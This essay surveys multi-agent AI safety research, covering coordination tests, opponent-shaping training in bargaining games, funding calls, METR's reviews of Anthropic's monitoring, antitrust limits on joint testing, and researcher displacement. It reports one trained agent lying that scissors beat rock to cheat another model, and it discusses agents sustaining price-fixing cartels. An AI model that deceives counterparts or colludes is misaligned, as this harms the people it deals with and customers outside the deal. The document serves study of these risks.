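| 72 billion parameters, first generation to 2.5 | 0.42 to 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

On the coordination test, models with about 8 billion parameters scored between 0.2 and 0.35 from the first generation to version 2.5, and the larger models barely improved either.

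The gap remains after accounting for the higher starting scores on the tests of understanding others, which left less room to rise. Between the first and third generations, the smaller Qwen models eliminated 53% of their errors on the ordinary tests but only 20% on the tests of understanding. The coordination result is less certain because that test has 198 questions, so a score of 0.3 has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

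A larger weakness is that the models only answered questions about interaction and didn't interact with anyone. The models are also well behind today's frontier. In Anthropic's experiment where four agents had to pool private facts, Mythos 5 did far better than the company's other models, which suggests that at least some group skills improve with newer models. Hu and colleagues give good reason not to assume that such skills arrive automatically, but their results don't rule this out.

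### Training language models with these methods

Language models start with an advantage over the small networks in older experiments because they have learned human habits of cooperation from text. But ordinary reinforcement learning can remove those habits. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three games, rewarding each agent only for its own results, and all of the models became greedy.

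In one of the games, two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they are honest and always give all the coins to the agent who values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both always demand all ten, they split the coins evenly and each averages 27.5.

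Piche's group compared greedy agents, agents rewarded for the pair's total score, and agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that needs less computation. Advantage Alignment encourages actions that help the other agent when the learner has recently done better than expected, and discourages them when the learner has done worse.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
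|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Rewarded for the total | Rewarded for the total | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Rewarded for the total | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents rewarded for their combined total did best when playing each other, but were easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of those gains but lost little to greedy partners. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to earn as much as it could against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, learned to cheat. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, accepted this.

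The method is still fragile. Two of eight training runs with Qwen ended with greedy agents. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires information about how well the other agent is doing. A lab can get this easily when it trains copies of its own model together, but rival labs would have to share it.

These experiments also show which skills carry over. Piche's group had agents practise against earlier versions of themselves, a technique long used in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Without it, agents in a second bargaining game went back to greedy play and their average dropped from 111 to 83. The group also adapted a standard way of training language models, comparing each game with others that had the same random starting conditions. Without this comparison, the average in the coin game fell from 41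 to 27. Someone who knew only one of the two fields might have missed one of these fixes.

Universities can run smaller experiments. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used a model with 2 billion parameters and one graphics processor. The shaper updated only after its opponent had learned over five games, so it could learn how its moves affected the opponent's learning without the calculations LOLA needs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's average payoff rose from 1 to 3.96, while its opponent's fell from 1 to 0.10. In a stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, both average payoffs rose from 1.30 to 3.96. Testing whether such methods still work on a frontier model would require its developer's help.

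### Safety, capability or both?

Labs want the same skills for their teams of agents, because a manager agent learning to delegate faces a changing environment when its coding agents are also learning. Hu and colleagues recommend training whole populations of models, partly so that the models can specialise as planners, executors and critics. Agapiou's group built Melting Pot partly to get capabilities researchers to consider social effects earlier, so the group never meant to separate the study of social effects from capabilities research.

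When all the agents serve one principal, a lab can reward the whole team's result. That makes good teammates, but the coin game shows that such agents can do badly with strangers. Leibo and colleagues found something similar in Melting Pot, where agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped less well with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own reward. Work on a company's internal teams therefore can't replace work on agents with different principals, and may even make those agents easier to exploit.

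Opponent shaping is closer to the multi-principal problem, but whether it improves safety depends on what the shaper gains from. Garcia Segura and colleagues used much the same method to exploit one opponent and to help another. Adding up the agents' payoffs would hide the difference. In their prisoner's dilemma, the total rose from 2 to 4.06 even though the opponent's payoff fell by nine-tenths. A project that claims to improve safety should at least report the other agents' results separately.

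Research on agents that learn to reciprocate should also report what happens to people outside the game, since such agents could sustain a cartel. Researchers could test this by placing agents trained with Advantage Alignment in a simulated market and comparing their prices with those of ordinary learners.

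## Universities, independent institutes and joint programmes

A university group could run that market experiment with open-weight models, and it would have no product to defend if the agents formed a cartel. In *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact* (Heaven, 2026), Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, says that academics can look far into the future and do work that isn't a priority at industry labs. He adds that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet", and that DeepMind would like one to exist.

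Anthropic has also asked outsiders for help. Its 2025 list of open problems, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, ends with learned governance, the idea of managing groups of agents with rules and incentives, as people manage their own groups. These rules might limit what agents can do in a given situation or reward considerate behaviour, and a system that learned its rules by watching the agents could respond to failures nobody had foreseen. Anthropic thinks the problem suits game theorists as well as experimenters. It warned that it didn't have the capacity to work on many of the listed problems, though it has since published its own multi-agent experiments.

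For example, a marketplace that noticed sellers' agents matching one another's prices might start publishing prices a week late, which makes undercutting more profitable. The agents would then adapt to the new rule, and the marketplace would adapt to them. Theorists could study this process without access to any AI model, asking whether it settles and, if so, whom it benefits.

Timing is a problem for Shah's argument. In June 2026 Shah thought that within a few months there would be enough agents in the economy to make the risks a real concern, and wanted to get ahead of that. A two-year university project that starts in January 2027 won't finish until January 2029. Universities are therefore a poor choice for measuring how often this year's agents collude, unless they already have the staff and software. They are better suited to research that stays useful for years. For example, the formula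 for when a cartel holds is much older than language models, yet it correctly predicted that making one seller short-sighted would lower prices.

### What universities reward and what they lack

Academic economists build their careers on journal articles, which can take years to appear. Assad and colleagues circulated their study of German petrol stations as a working paper in 2020, and the journal version came out in 2024. Other researchers could read the working paper in the meantime. But a young economist who needs published articles to get a permanent job has a reason to avoid questions about AI models that will be obsolete by the time the article is published.

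Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which decide within months, but reviewers there like new methods and surprising results. Multi-agent safety also needs people to repeat old tests on each new model, as Fish and colleagues did when they reran part of their GPT-4 pricing experiment on GPT-5.2, and to keep a simulated marketplace working for years after the first paper about it. Neither job produces many papers, and both require software engineers, whom universities find hard to hire.

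Research that combines fields can be hard to publish. Reviewers at an economics journal may see a study of learned market rules as engineering, while reviewers at a machine learning conference may find the economics familiar and the experiments small. Author order also causes trouble, because economists usually list authors alphabetically and machine learning researchers usually put the main contributor first.

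Computing costs are a more immediate limit. Suppose a university wins a two-year grant of $300,000, spends 10% on overheads, and hires one postdoctoral researcher at a total cost of $100,000 a year. It has $70,000 left. Running Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios 20 times each takes 68 billion tokens, which would cost $68,000 at a made-up average price of $1 per million tokens. The group could test one model once and would have $2,000 left to test another model or a remedy.

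Universities also compete with labs for staff. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points to labs' "ever-growing pay packages" and cites a report that Meta hired one researcher away from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million, 20 times the whole budget of the June 2026 funding call. That unusually large package is a poor guide to what a typical postdoctoral researcher could earn, but even a much smaller offer can end a two-year project if the only person who understands the software leaves halfway through. That person might do similar work at the lab, but the university loses the project and often the ability to train the next student.

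### How the $10 million call divides the work

The funders of the June 2026 call chose four areas that suit universities and nonprofits to different degrees.

| Area | What a university or nonprofit can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Testbeds, such as virtual marketplaces | Build them, and run models that are on sale | Unreleased models |
| The science of agent networks: how groups gain abilities, fail or become unstable | Develop theories and run simulations | Records of real groups of agents, to check predictions |
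| Infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment | Attack existing protocols and design better ones | Companies willing to adopt the improvements |
| Oversight and control | Build monitors and try them on simulated agents | Deployment records, and someone with the authority to respond to an alarm |

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for a pilot study or a narrow technical question, or $300,000 to $1 million for a more ambitious project, with one to two years to do the work. The budget would pay for ten of the largest grants or 33 grants of $300,000. That is enough to start a field but not to sustain one. Heaven notes that DeepMind's research teams have far larger budgets.

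Companies can't lead a project, but they can join one led by a university or nonprofit. Andon Labs, for example, could not have applied alone to extend its vending-machine contest, but it could have been a partner in a university's application. Independent researchers could apply too if they found an eligible nonprofit to manage the money.

The funders also ask whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem, a test they call "philanthropic fit". A project on price-fixing between different firms' agents should pass easily, because the firms profit from the price-fixing. A project to make one company's coding agents check their work should do poorly, because the company can solve that problem itself and has a reason to. Identity protocols are harder to judge. Fraud costs payment companies money, so they will pay for some security,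 but each may prefer a system that ties customers to its own platform. Reviewers weigh this test together with seven other considerations, so a project could do badly on it and still win funding.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, projects funded under the call may not include lobbying, and research that mainly argues for a specific policy or law is out of scope. Charities often have rules like this, but they exclude useful work if Paul Christiano was right that the best response to many multi-agent problems is to improve markets and democratic institutions. A grant could pay for a study of whether delaying the publication of prices breaks up a cartel of agents, but drafting and promoting a law to require the delay would need other funding.

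The terms fit long-range research less well than Shah's argument suggests. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic foundation that manages the call, usually pays for large projects one year at a time and doesn't guarantee the next year's money. Some universities won't hire a postdoctoral researcher until they have the full salary, so the foundation can pay several years in advance if a university shows that its rules require it. The foundation also limits overheads to 10% of the award on projects it funds. The limit leaves more money for research, but many universities normally charge much higher overheads and would have to find the difference elsewhere.

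Applications closed on 8 August, and Google DeepMind expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. No announcement was easy to find in early December, though a recent one might not yet appear in search results. Until the list is public, outsiders cannot tell whether the funders spread the money over all four areas or spent most of it on one.

### Public money for open tools

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body and a partner in the June call, has a larger programme of its own called Scaling Trust. It has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf, online and through machines in the physical world. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tool-building projects, three involving the universities of Cambridge or Edinburgh. One team is designing interaction protocols automatically, another is testing how well agents can find flaws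 in cryptographic protocols, and a third is putting watermarks into robots' movements.

ARIA is also paying two teams to work on theory. One idea is a "self-proving" model, which would learn to accompany each answer with a proof that others can check. If an unfamiliar supplier's agent could prove that it had calculated a delivery schedule correctly, the customer's agent could rely on the calculation without trusting the supplier or knowing which company built its model. But such proofs help only with claims that can be stated mathematically, so they couldn't establish that the supplier meant to deliver.

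ARIA's programme avoids some weaknesses of university research. Everything is open source by default, so other groups can inspect the tools and build on them. ARIA awards new grants every quarter, which lets it fill gaps as they appear. It also plans a contest called the Arena, where tools and agents face open-ended tasks while others try to break them. This gives people a reason besides publishing papers to keep their software working.

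Better coordination can still harm outsiders. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the thinking behind Scaling Trust as a case for letting agents make contracts securely, automatically and without intermediaries. In the cartel example, either seller could gain $2,000 in a week by undercutting the other. If their agents signed a contract that automatically fined an undercutter $2,500, the cartel would hold even if the sellers met only once. No court would knowingly enforce such a contract, but an automatic one might not need a court. The Arena would be more useful for safety if some of its tasks included customers who lose money when agents cooperate, and if the scoring counted those losses.

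Nonprofit institutes can do work that universities and funding agencies are not set up to do. They can employ engineers to maintain a testbed, and they don't have to convince a journal that the work is new. The Cooperative AI Foundation's main contribution to the June call was helping to unite a lab, a philanthropic foundation, a government agency and Google's charitable arm around a single research agenda. Other institutes specialise in gaining access to the labs.

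### What METR's reviewers saw

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, with a fuller version for internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, who work at METR, read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low in July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

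After reading some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful academic who read only the published report would have overrated the monitoring. This matters a lot for multi-agent safety because group failures among deployed agents are among the hardest things to study without a company's records.

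Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly limited review only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, but could publish less of what it found. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other AI developers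 move faster. METR responded with a table describing, as far as it could, which important evidence it was and wasn't allowed to discuss.

Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust. Cotra (2026) objects to this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and outsiders need to see the evidence to work out what good methods and standards would be. The objection applies at least as strongly to groups of agents, where researchers have had less time to develop methods. A company may have good reasons to hide how it trains a model, but it has much less reason to hide a scenario in which two agents share a calendar, or how often they double-book it. Before they start, evaluators could ask for permission to publish that kind of evidence.

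Outside review can also improve what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) reported that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR said it expected the public version to change.

### Labs that pay for criticism

Google DeepMind is helping to fund research on what might go wrong when its agents interact with other companies' agents. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported both the sepsis experiment and the study of shared resources. Such funding could make researchers less critical of the companies that pay them.

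The results of those two studies were mixed for Anthropic. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and reported that a recent one did far worse in teams. Paliskara and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 never interfered with other users' jobs, while models from OpenAI and Alibaba did. There's no sign that the funding shaped that second result, but readers have more reason to want it checked because it favours the funder. Rival labs can check it by running the scenarios once the group releases them.

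Funding probably has more influence on which questions researchers ask than on the results they report. A lab might gladly pay for a study of whether agents misunderstand one another, but be less keen to fund one on whether its business model depends on agents that bargain ruthlessly for their owners. The second study could go undone without anyone falsifying results.

The joint call reduces this problem but does not remove it. Google is one funder among several, and Schmidt Sciences runs the process. Schmidt Sciences usually gives its awards as gifts and claims no ownership of what researchers produce. However, the funders consider applications jointly, and whichever funder pays for a project may propose extra conditions. Any conditions that both sides accept will go into the award document, so publishing these documents would let readers judge the conditions. The partners could go further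 by letting only the non-commercial funders select projects that test Google's models. ARIA, which has public money and no model to sell, could also fund the questions that labs find least attractive.

### Access that a lab can withdraw

Researchers who need to do more than query a model have to ask the lab for permission, and a lab that dislikes their last report can refuse their next request. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions under the terms it announced in October. Anthropic can still demand that METR remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

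SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't provide that check because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

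Gyges is right that access by invitation is not regulation, but that doesn't make it useless. METR has publicly reported that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker from the inside, that the July models may have crossed a warning threshold, and that Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence. A captured evaluator would have had good reason to leave out all three. The arrangement might still fail over time if evaluators learn which findings lead companies to withdraw access. Their influence depends on access, so they have something to lose. Apollo Research, for instance, was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it argued that existing outside access was insufficient.

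Permission is a bigger obstacle in multi-agent work than in single-model work because a test may need several labs to agree. If each of five labs independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to a deep test of its model, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reluctant lab can also keep its model out of the very groups in which that model would cause trouble.

A respected outside body can improve those odds. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the agents they use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot showed that four rivals will give information to the same evaluator in the same month, though it didn't examine how one company's agents deal with another's. The evaluator could start by asking each company who can see all the messages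 in its own agent teams, who can stop a team, and what happens when an outside agent joins.

Law could make researchers' access to models less dependent on labs' goodwill. The European Union's AI Act already sets evaluation and reporting requirements for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. If regulators also required tests of models in groups, every lab would have the same duty, and an evaluator who reported bad results would have less to fear. Until then, researchers can protect themselves by using commercially available models as much as possible, since permission is rarely a problem, and asking for deeper access only for questions that need it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to an EconoTimes report citing TechCrunch.

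### Testing rivals' models together

Antitrust law stops competing firms from acting together at their customers' expense. It is one of the main protections against price-fixing, but it may also discourage the labs from testing whether their agents fix prices. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs even if their fears have no good legal basis. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

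Felstead identifies four concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and sharing commercially sensitive information. The first and last are the most relevant to a joint test, and a sensible design could reduce both. The following examples are no substitute for legal advice.

| Step in a joint test | Why it might cause concern | A safer way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios | Little reason for concern, unless the discussion turns to products | Publish the scenarios |
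| Supplying unreleased models | Rivals could learn about new abilities and launch dates | Give the models to an independent tester |
| Sharing results | Rivals could learn where each product is weak | Send each lab only the details about its own model, and publish the overall failure rates |
| Acting on a failure | An agreement to delay releases would restrict output | Let each lab decide alone |

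If a failure appears only when two companies' agents meet, the best response may be for both companies to wait until they have a fix. A company that waits alone loses sales and may prevent little harm, since its rival's new agents will keep meeting older ones. Felstead counts agreed pauses among the useful forms of cooperation and proposes new laws or official guidance to give labs more legal certainty. Existing rules for joint research could serve as a model. Until 2024, the two American antitrust agencies' official position was that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers may benefit when they do.

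The labs already have an organisation that could host joint work. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit with a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. According to Felstead, the public knows very little about how that arrangement works. An institute that takes no money from the labs would be a more convincing tester than the Forum, but the Forum could help it recruit the labs.

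OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that competitors can examine each other's models. In the summer of 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings. Felstead cites this as an example of labs testing one another's systems. The exercise required little joint decision-making, so it is a useful precedent for labs whose lawyers are cautious about collaboration.

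But the two companies didn't put their agents to work in the same environment for different users, so the exercise couldn't show whether the agents would collude, misread each other's intentions or fight over a shared resource. It also left out models that neither company had released.

A follow-up could start small, with one model from each company and groups of four agents in the same role. There would be five possible combinations, three of which mix the two models, so running each mixed group 30 times would take 90 runs. Suppose the two single-model groups each failed in 1 run out of 30, while the mixed groups failed in 9, 11 and 10. Each company's own tests would look reassuring, and so would another exercise like the one in 2025. The mixed groups would also fail at about the same rate whichever model was in the majority, so neither company could use the results to blame the other's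 model.

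## How funding one field can take researchers from another

Researchers have to design that joint test, run the groups of agents and read the transcripts. If they would otherwise have checked whether a single model lies, single-model alignment research loses their work.

The shortage of senior researchers in AI safety is a good reason to worry that funding one field could take them from another. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They had plenty of talented juniors to choose from but few senior people to supervise them, and a senior researcher can take on only so many before the quality of supervision drops. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of recent writing on hiring, describes the same shortage. It forecasts that research fellowships will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in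 2026. If one supervisor can look after four of them (a figure assumed for illustration), they will need 500 to 625 supervisors.

A new field needs supervisors too. The obvious person to lead experiments on groups of agents is someone who already runs experiments on single agents, can tell a real failure from a bug in the test, and can teach others to do the same. If that person leaves an alignment team, its junior researchers may lose their supervisor. Nobody appears to have argued in print that multi-agent safety in particular is taking researchers from alignment, so this argument rests on general claims about a shortage of researchers.

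The best reply to this concern is that much of the new money goes to people who would never have worked on alignment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an early agenda for research on cooperation among AI systems, lists political science, law, economics, sociology, psychology and neuroscience as fields that could help. Few people in those fields would otherwise have worked on alignment topics such as interpretability.

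But alignment can recruit outsiders too. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, which had by then raised £27 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply mechanism design to aligning and controlling AI systems. AISI's *The Alignment Project* invites researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". So when a funder hires an economist for multi-agent safety, alignment may lose a potential recruit even if that economist has never worked on it.

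### The break-even arithmetic

Suppose a funder recruits ten people to multi-agent safety. Three would have worked on it anyway, two would have worked on single-model alignment, and five would have worked on neither. Call the first share a and the second share, the displacement rate, d, so a = 0.3 and d = 0.2. Let v_m be the value of one researcher's work on multi-agent safety, and v_s the value of one researcher's work on single-model alignment.

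The three who would have done the work anyway add nothing. The other seven add v_m each, and alignment loses v_s twice. The funding therefore does more good than leaving the money unspent when

(1 − a)v_m > d·v_s.

Funding multi-agent safety breaks even if a researcher in that field does about 29% as much good as one in alignment (v_m/v_s = 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29).

Now suppose the same money could hire ten people for single-model alignment instead, and that a share e of them would be new to it. If e = 0.5, alignment gains five researchers. To be the better choice, multi-agent safety has to make up for those five as well as the two it displaces:

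(1 − a)v_m > (d + e)v_s.

The break-even ratio rises to 0.7/0.7 = 1. This comparison is realistic for at least some of the money, because Schmidt Sciences and ARIA support both the Alignment Project and the June 2026 call for multi-agent research.

The table keeps a at 0.3 and e at 0.5 and varies the displacement rate.

| Displacement rate d | Break-even v_m/v_s if the money would go unspent | Break-even v_m/v_s if it could fund alignment |
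|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 1.29 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.71 |

The middle column never goes above 1, because a and d are shares of the same group and can't add up to more than 1. So if the money has no other use, displacement does net harm only when a researcher does less good in multi-agent safety than in alignment. In the right-hand column, the bar is 0.71 even when nobody leaves alignment. With these numbers, the other possible uses of the money matter more than the loss of researchers from alignment.

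The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. It gives every researcher in a field the same value. It also gives no value to the other work that the five people who would have done neither kind of safety research might have done, such as research on kidney-donation schemes.

Alignment employers may also fill the jobs that people leave. If they replace half of those who leave with newcomers to alignment, the effective displacement rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Funding for alignment can, in turn, take people from multi-agent safety. If one in ten alignment recruits came from multi-agent safety, the second break-even ratio would fall from 1 to 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

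It's also easy to overestimate d by counting everyone with the right skills. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so 41 teams wrote full proposals and weren't funded. It had planned to open another round in the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. Someone from one of those teams who takes a job in multi-agent safety could have done alignment research, but may have had no way to get paid for it. They should count toward the displacement rate only if they would otherwise have found paid alignment work.

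Funders already consider whether a project would happen without them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, judges neglectedness by asking "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" A project that nobody else would take on can do well on that test even if its leader abandons a valuable alignment project to run it. Asking applicants what they would do without the grant would help funders estimate what work it displaces, though applicants have a reason to say they would do nothing useful.

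Nobody has measured v_m/v_s, and it must vary a lot within each field. For example, Critch's helpfulness scores, taken literally, imply that computational social choice is seven times as valuable as preference learning, a ratio above every threshold in the table. They also imply that multi-agent reinforcement learning is only half as valuable as limiting side effects. At a displacement rate of 0.2, a ratio of 0.5 makes funding multi-agent work better than leaving the money unspent, but worse than funding alignment.

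### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Economists have studied how much money it takes to move scientists from one topic to another. The best evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH lets scientists propose their own topics for most of the research it funds, but it sometimes sets money aside for topics it has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) compared the text of the NIH's calls for proposals on these chosen topics with what scientists had already published, using software that scored two documents as similar if they shared topics, especially rare ones. Myers then estimated how similarity and money affected who applied, allowing for the number of competitors each scientist could expect.

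A 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that getting a scientist to move one standard deviation away from their previous work took a fourfold increase in expected funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a very similar next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, again in rhesus monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

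At AISI's success rate of about 7.5%, a $1 million grant from the June call would be worth $75,000 on average to an applicant. Attracting people one standard deviation further away would take $300,000 on average, so the funder would need to offer $4 million at the same success rate or $1 million at a 30% success rate.

These figures may be too high for AI research. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while someone who moves from testing one agent to testing four keeps the same computers and much of the same code. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so scientists may already have liked these topics less than average.

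But if AI researchers resemble NIH scientists at all, a call for proposals will mostly attract people who already work close to its topic, so funders can influence the displacement rate by choosing the topic. A call for experiments on teams of coding agents will appeal to alignment researchers who already test coding agents, while a call for auction rules that resist collusion will appeal to economists. The displacement rate could be 0.5 for the first call and close to zero for the second.

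Outsiders also face difficulties unrelated to their research topic. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the high price of targeted research. That helps the field receiving the money, but if the recruits are better than average, alignment loses more than v_s with each one who leaves.

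In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) studied 21 targeted calls for grant proposals that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They matched applicants with similar scientists who hadn't applied, and measured how close each person's later publications came to the text of the call. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did. Surprisingly, the study detected no difference in how fast applicants moved between those who won funding and those who didn't.

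Perhaps writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators they keep whether or not they get the money. Or perhaps the applicants were already moving toward the field, and matching them on their past work didn't account for this. The second explanation would mean a is high. If a were 0.6 instead of 0.3, with d still 0.2, the break-even ratios would be 0.5 and 1.75.

If the first explanation is right, a call can change what researchers study even if it never funds them. An alignment researcher who applied to the June call, was rejected, and kept studying groups of agents would not appear in any count of the people it recruited. The change may not last, though. Mancuso and Broström note that winners of NIH's targeted grants at first published work close to the call's aims, but moved away from them again after a few years.

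### When research money raises pay

New money can also raise the pay of existing researchers without producing much new research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used American wage data to show that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. This happens because most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay does little to increase the number of scientists. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well such spending works may be 30% to 50% too high, so a programme that seems to buy ten researchers' worth of work may buy only about seven.

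Pay differences across occupations support this explanation. According to Postrel's *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the same pay rises. If a booming economy had been lifting everyone's pay, theirs should have risen similarly.

Goolsbee also found that higher pay hurts employers who receive none of the new money. Suppose 100 researchers could work in either field of AI safety, each earning $200,000, and a new funder of multi-agent safety adds $2 million to the $20 million that employers already spend on them. If nobody new can enter, pay rises by 10% and the number of researchers stays at 100. If some newcomers enter and pay rises by only 5%, the money supports about 105. At that pay, an alignment institute with a fixed budget of $2 million can afford 9.5 researchers instead of 10. It loses half a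 researcher even if none of its staff move to multi-agent safety, and a survey of the new recruits would not show this loss.

A $10 million funding call is probably too small to change what machine learning researchers in general earn, since labs and other technology companies spend far more to hire them. It could still raise pay for the few people who know both multi-agent reinforcement learning and large language models.

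Researchers are also easier to find in some fields than they were. Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos* (2026) reports that the government has frozen or cancelled thousands of grants, and that the National Science Foundation and NIH are making only three-quarters as many awards as usual. NIH used to issue as many as 850 calls a year for particular kinds of research, but issued 120 in 2025. When scientists are short of money, a new grant is more likely to keep someone in research and less likely to start a bidding war. If Myers is right about the cost of switching, few virologists will move into multi-agent AI safety, but the National Science Foundation also funds economists and computer scientists, whose work is closer to it.

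### Why individual choices can leave a field empty

So far displacement has looked like a cost. It can also be an improvement, if too many people have chosen the same field.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can either study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays. In the story, only model-building would have succeeded, so they still haven't found the structure.

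Kitcher gives each method a chance of success that grows with n, the number of people using it:

p(1 − e^(−kn)).

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k is how quickly the chance rises toward p as workers are added. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their separate chances. Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and k is 0.2 for both.

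| How the chemists choose | Use X-rays | Build models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the more promising method | 20 | 0 | 49% |
| Each wants the best chance of winning a prize | 14 | 6 | 68% |
| A planner divides them | 11 | 9 | 70% |

The planner does better because the twentieth chemist on X-rays adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first chemist to build models adds 5.4. Likewise, v_m and v_s should measure what one more researcher would add to each field. Even if alignment is the more important problem, an alignment researcher may do more good by leaving it if many people work on it and hardly anyone works on the alternative. This advantage shrinks as more people switch.

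The prize-seekers come close to the planner's result for selfish reasons. Everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so a method becomes less attractive as more people use it. Kitcher concludes that ambition can help science by spreading researchers across methods. In AI safety, a young researcher might choose multi-agent work partly because it's easier to become known in a small field.

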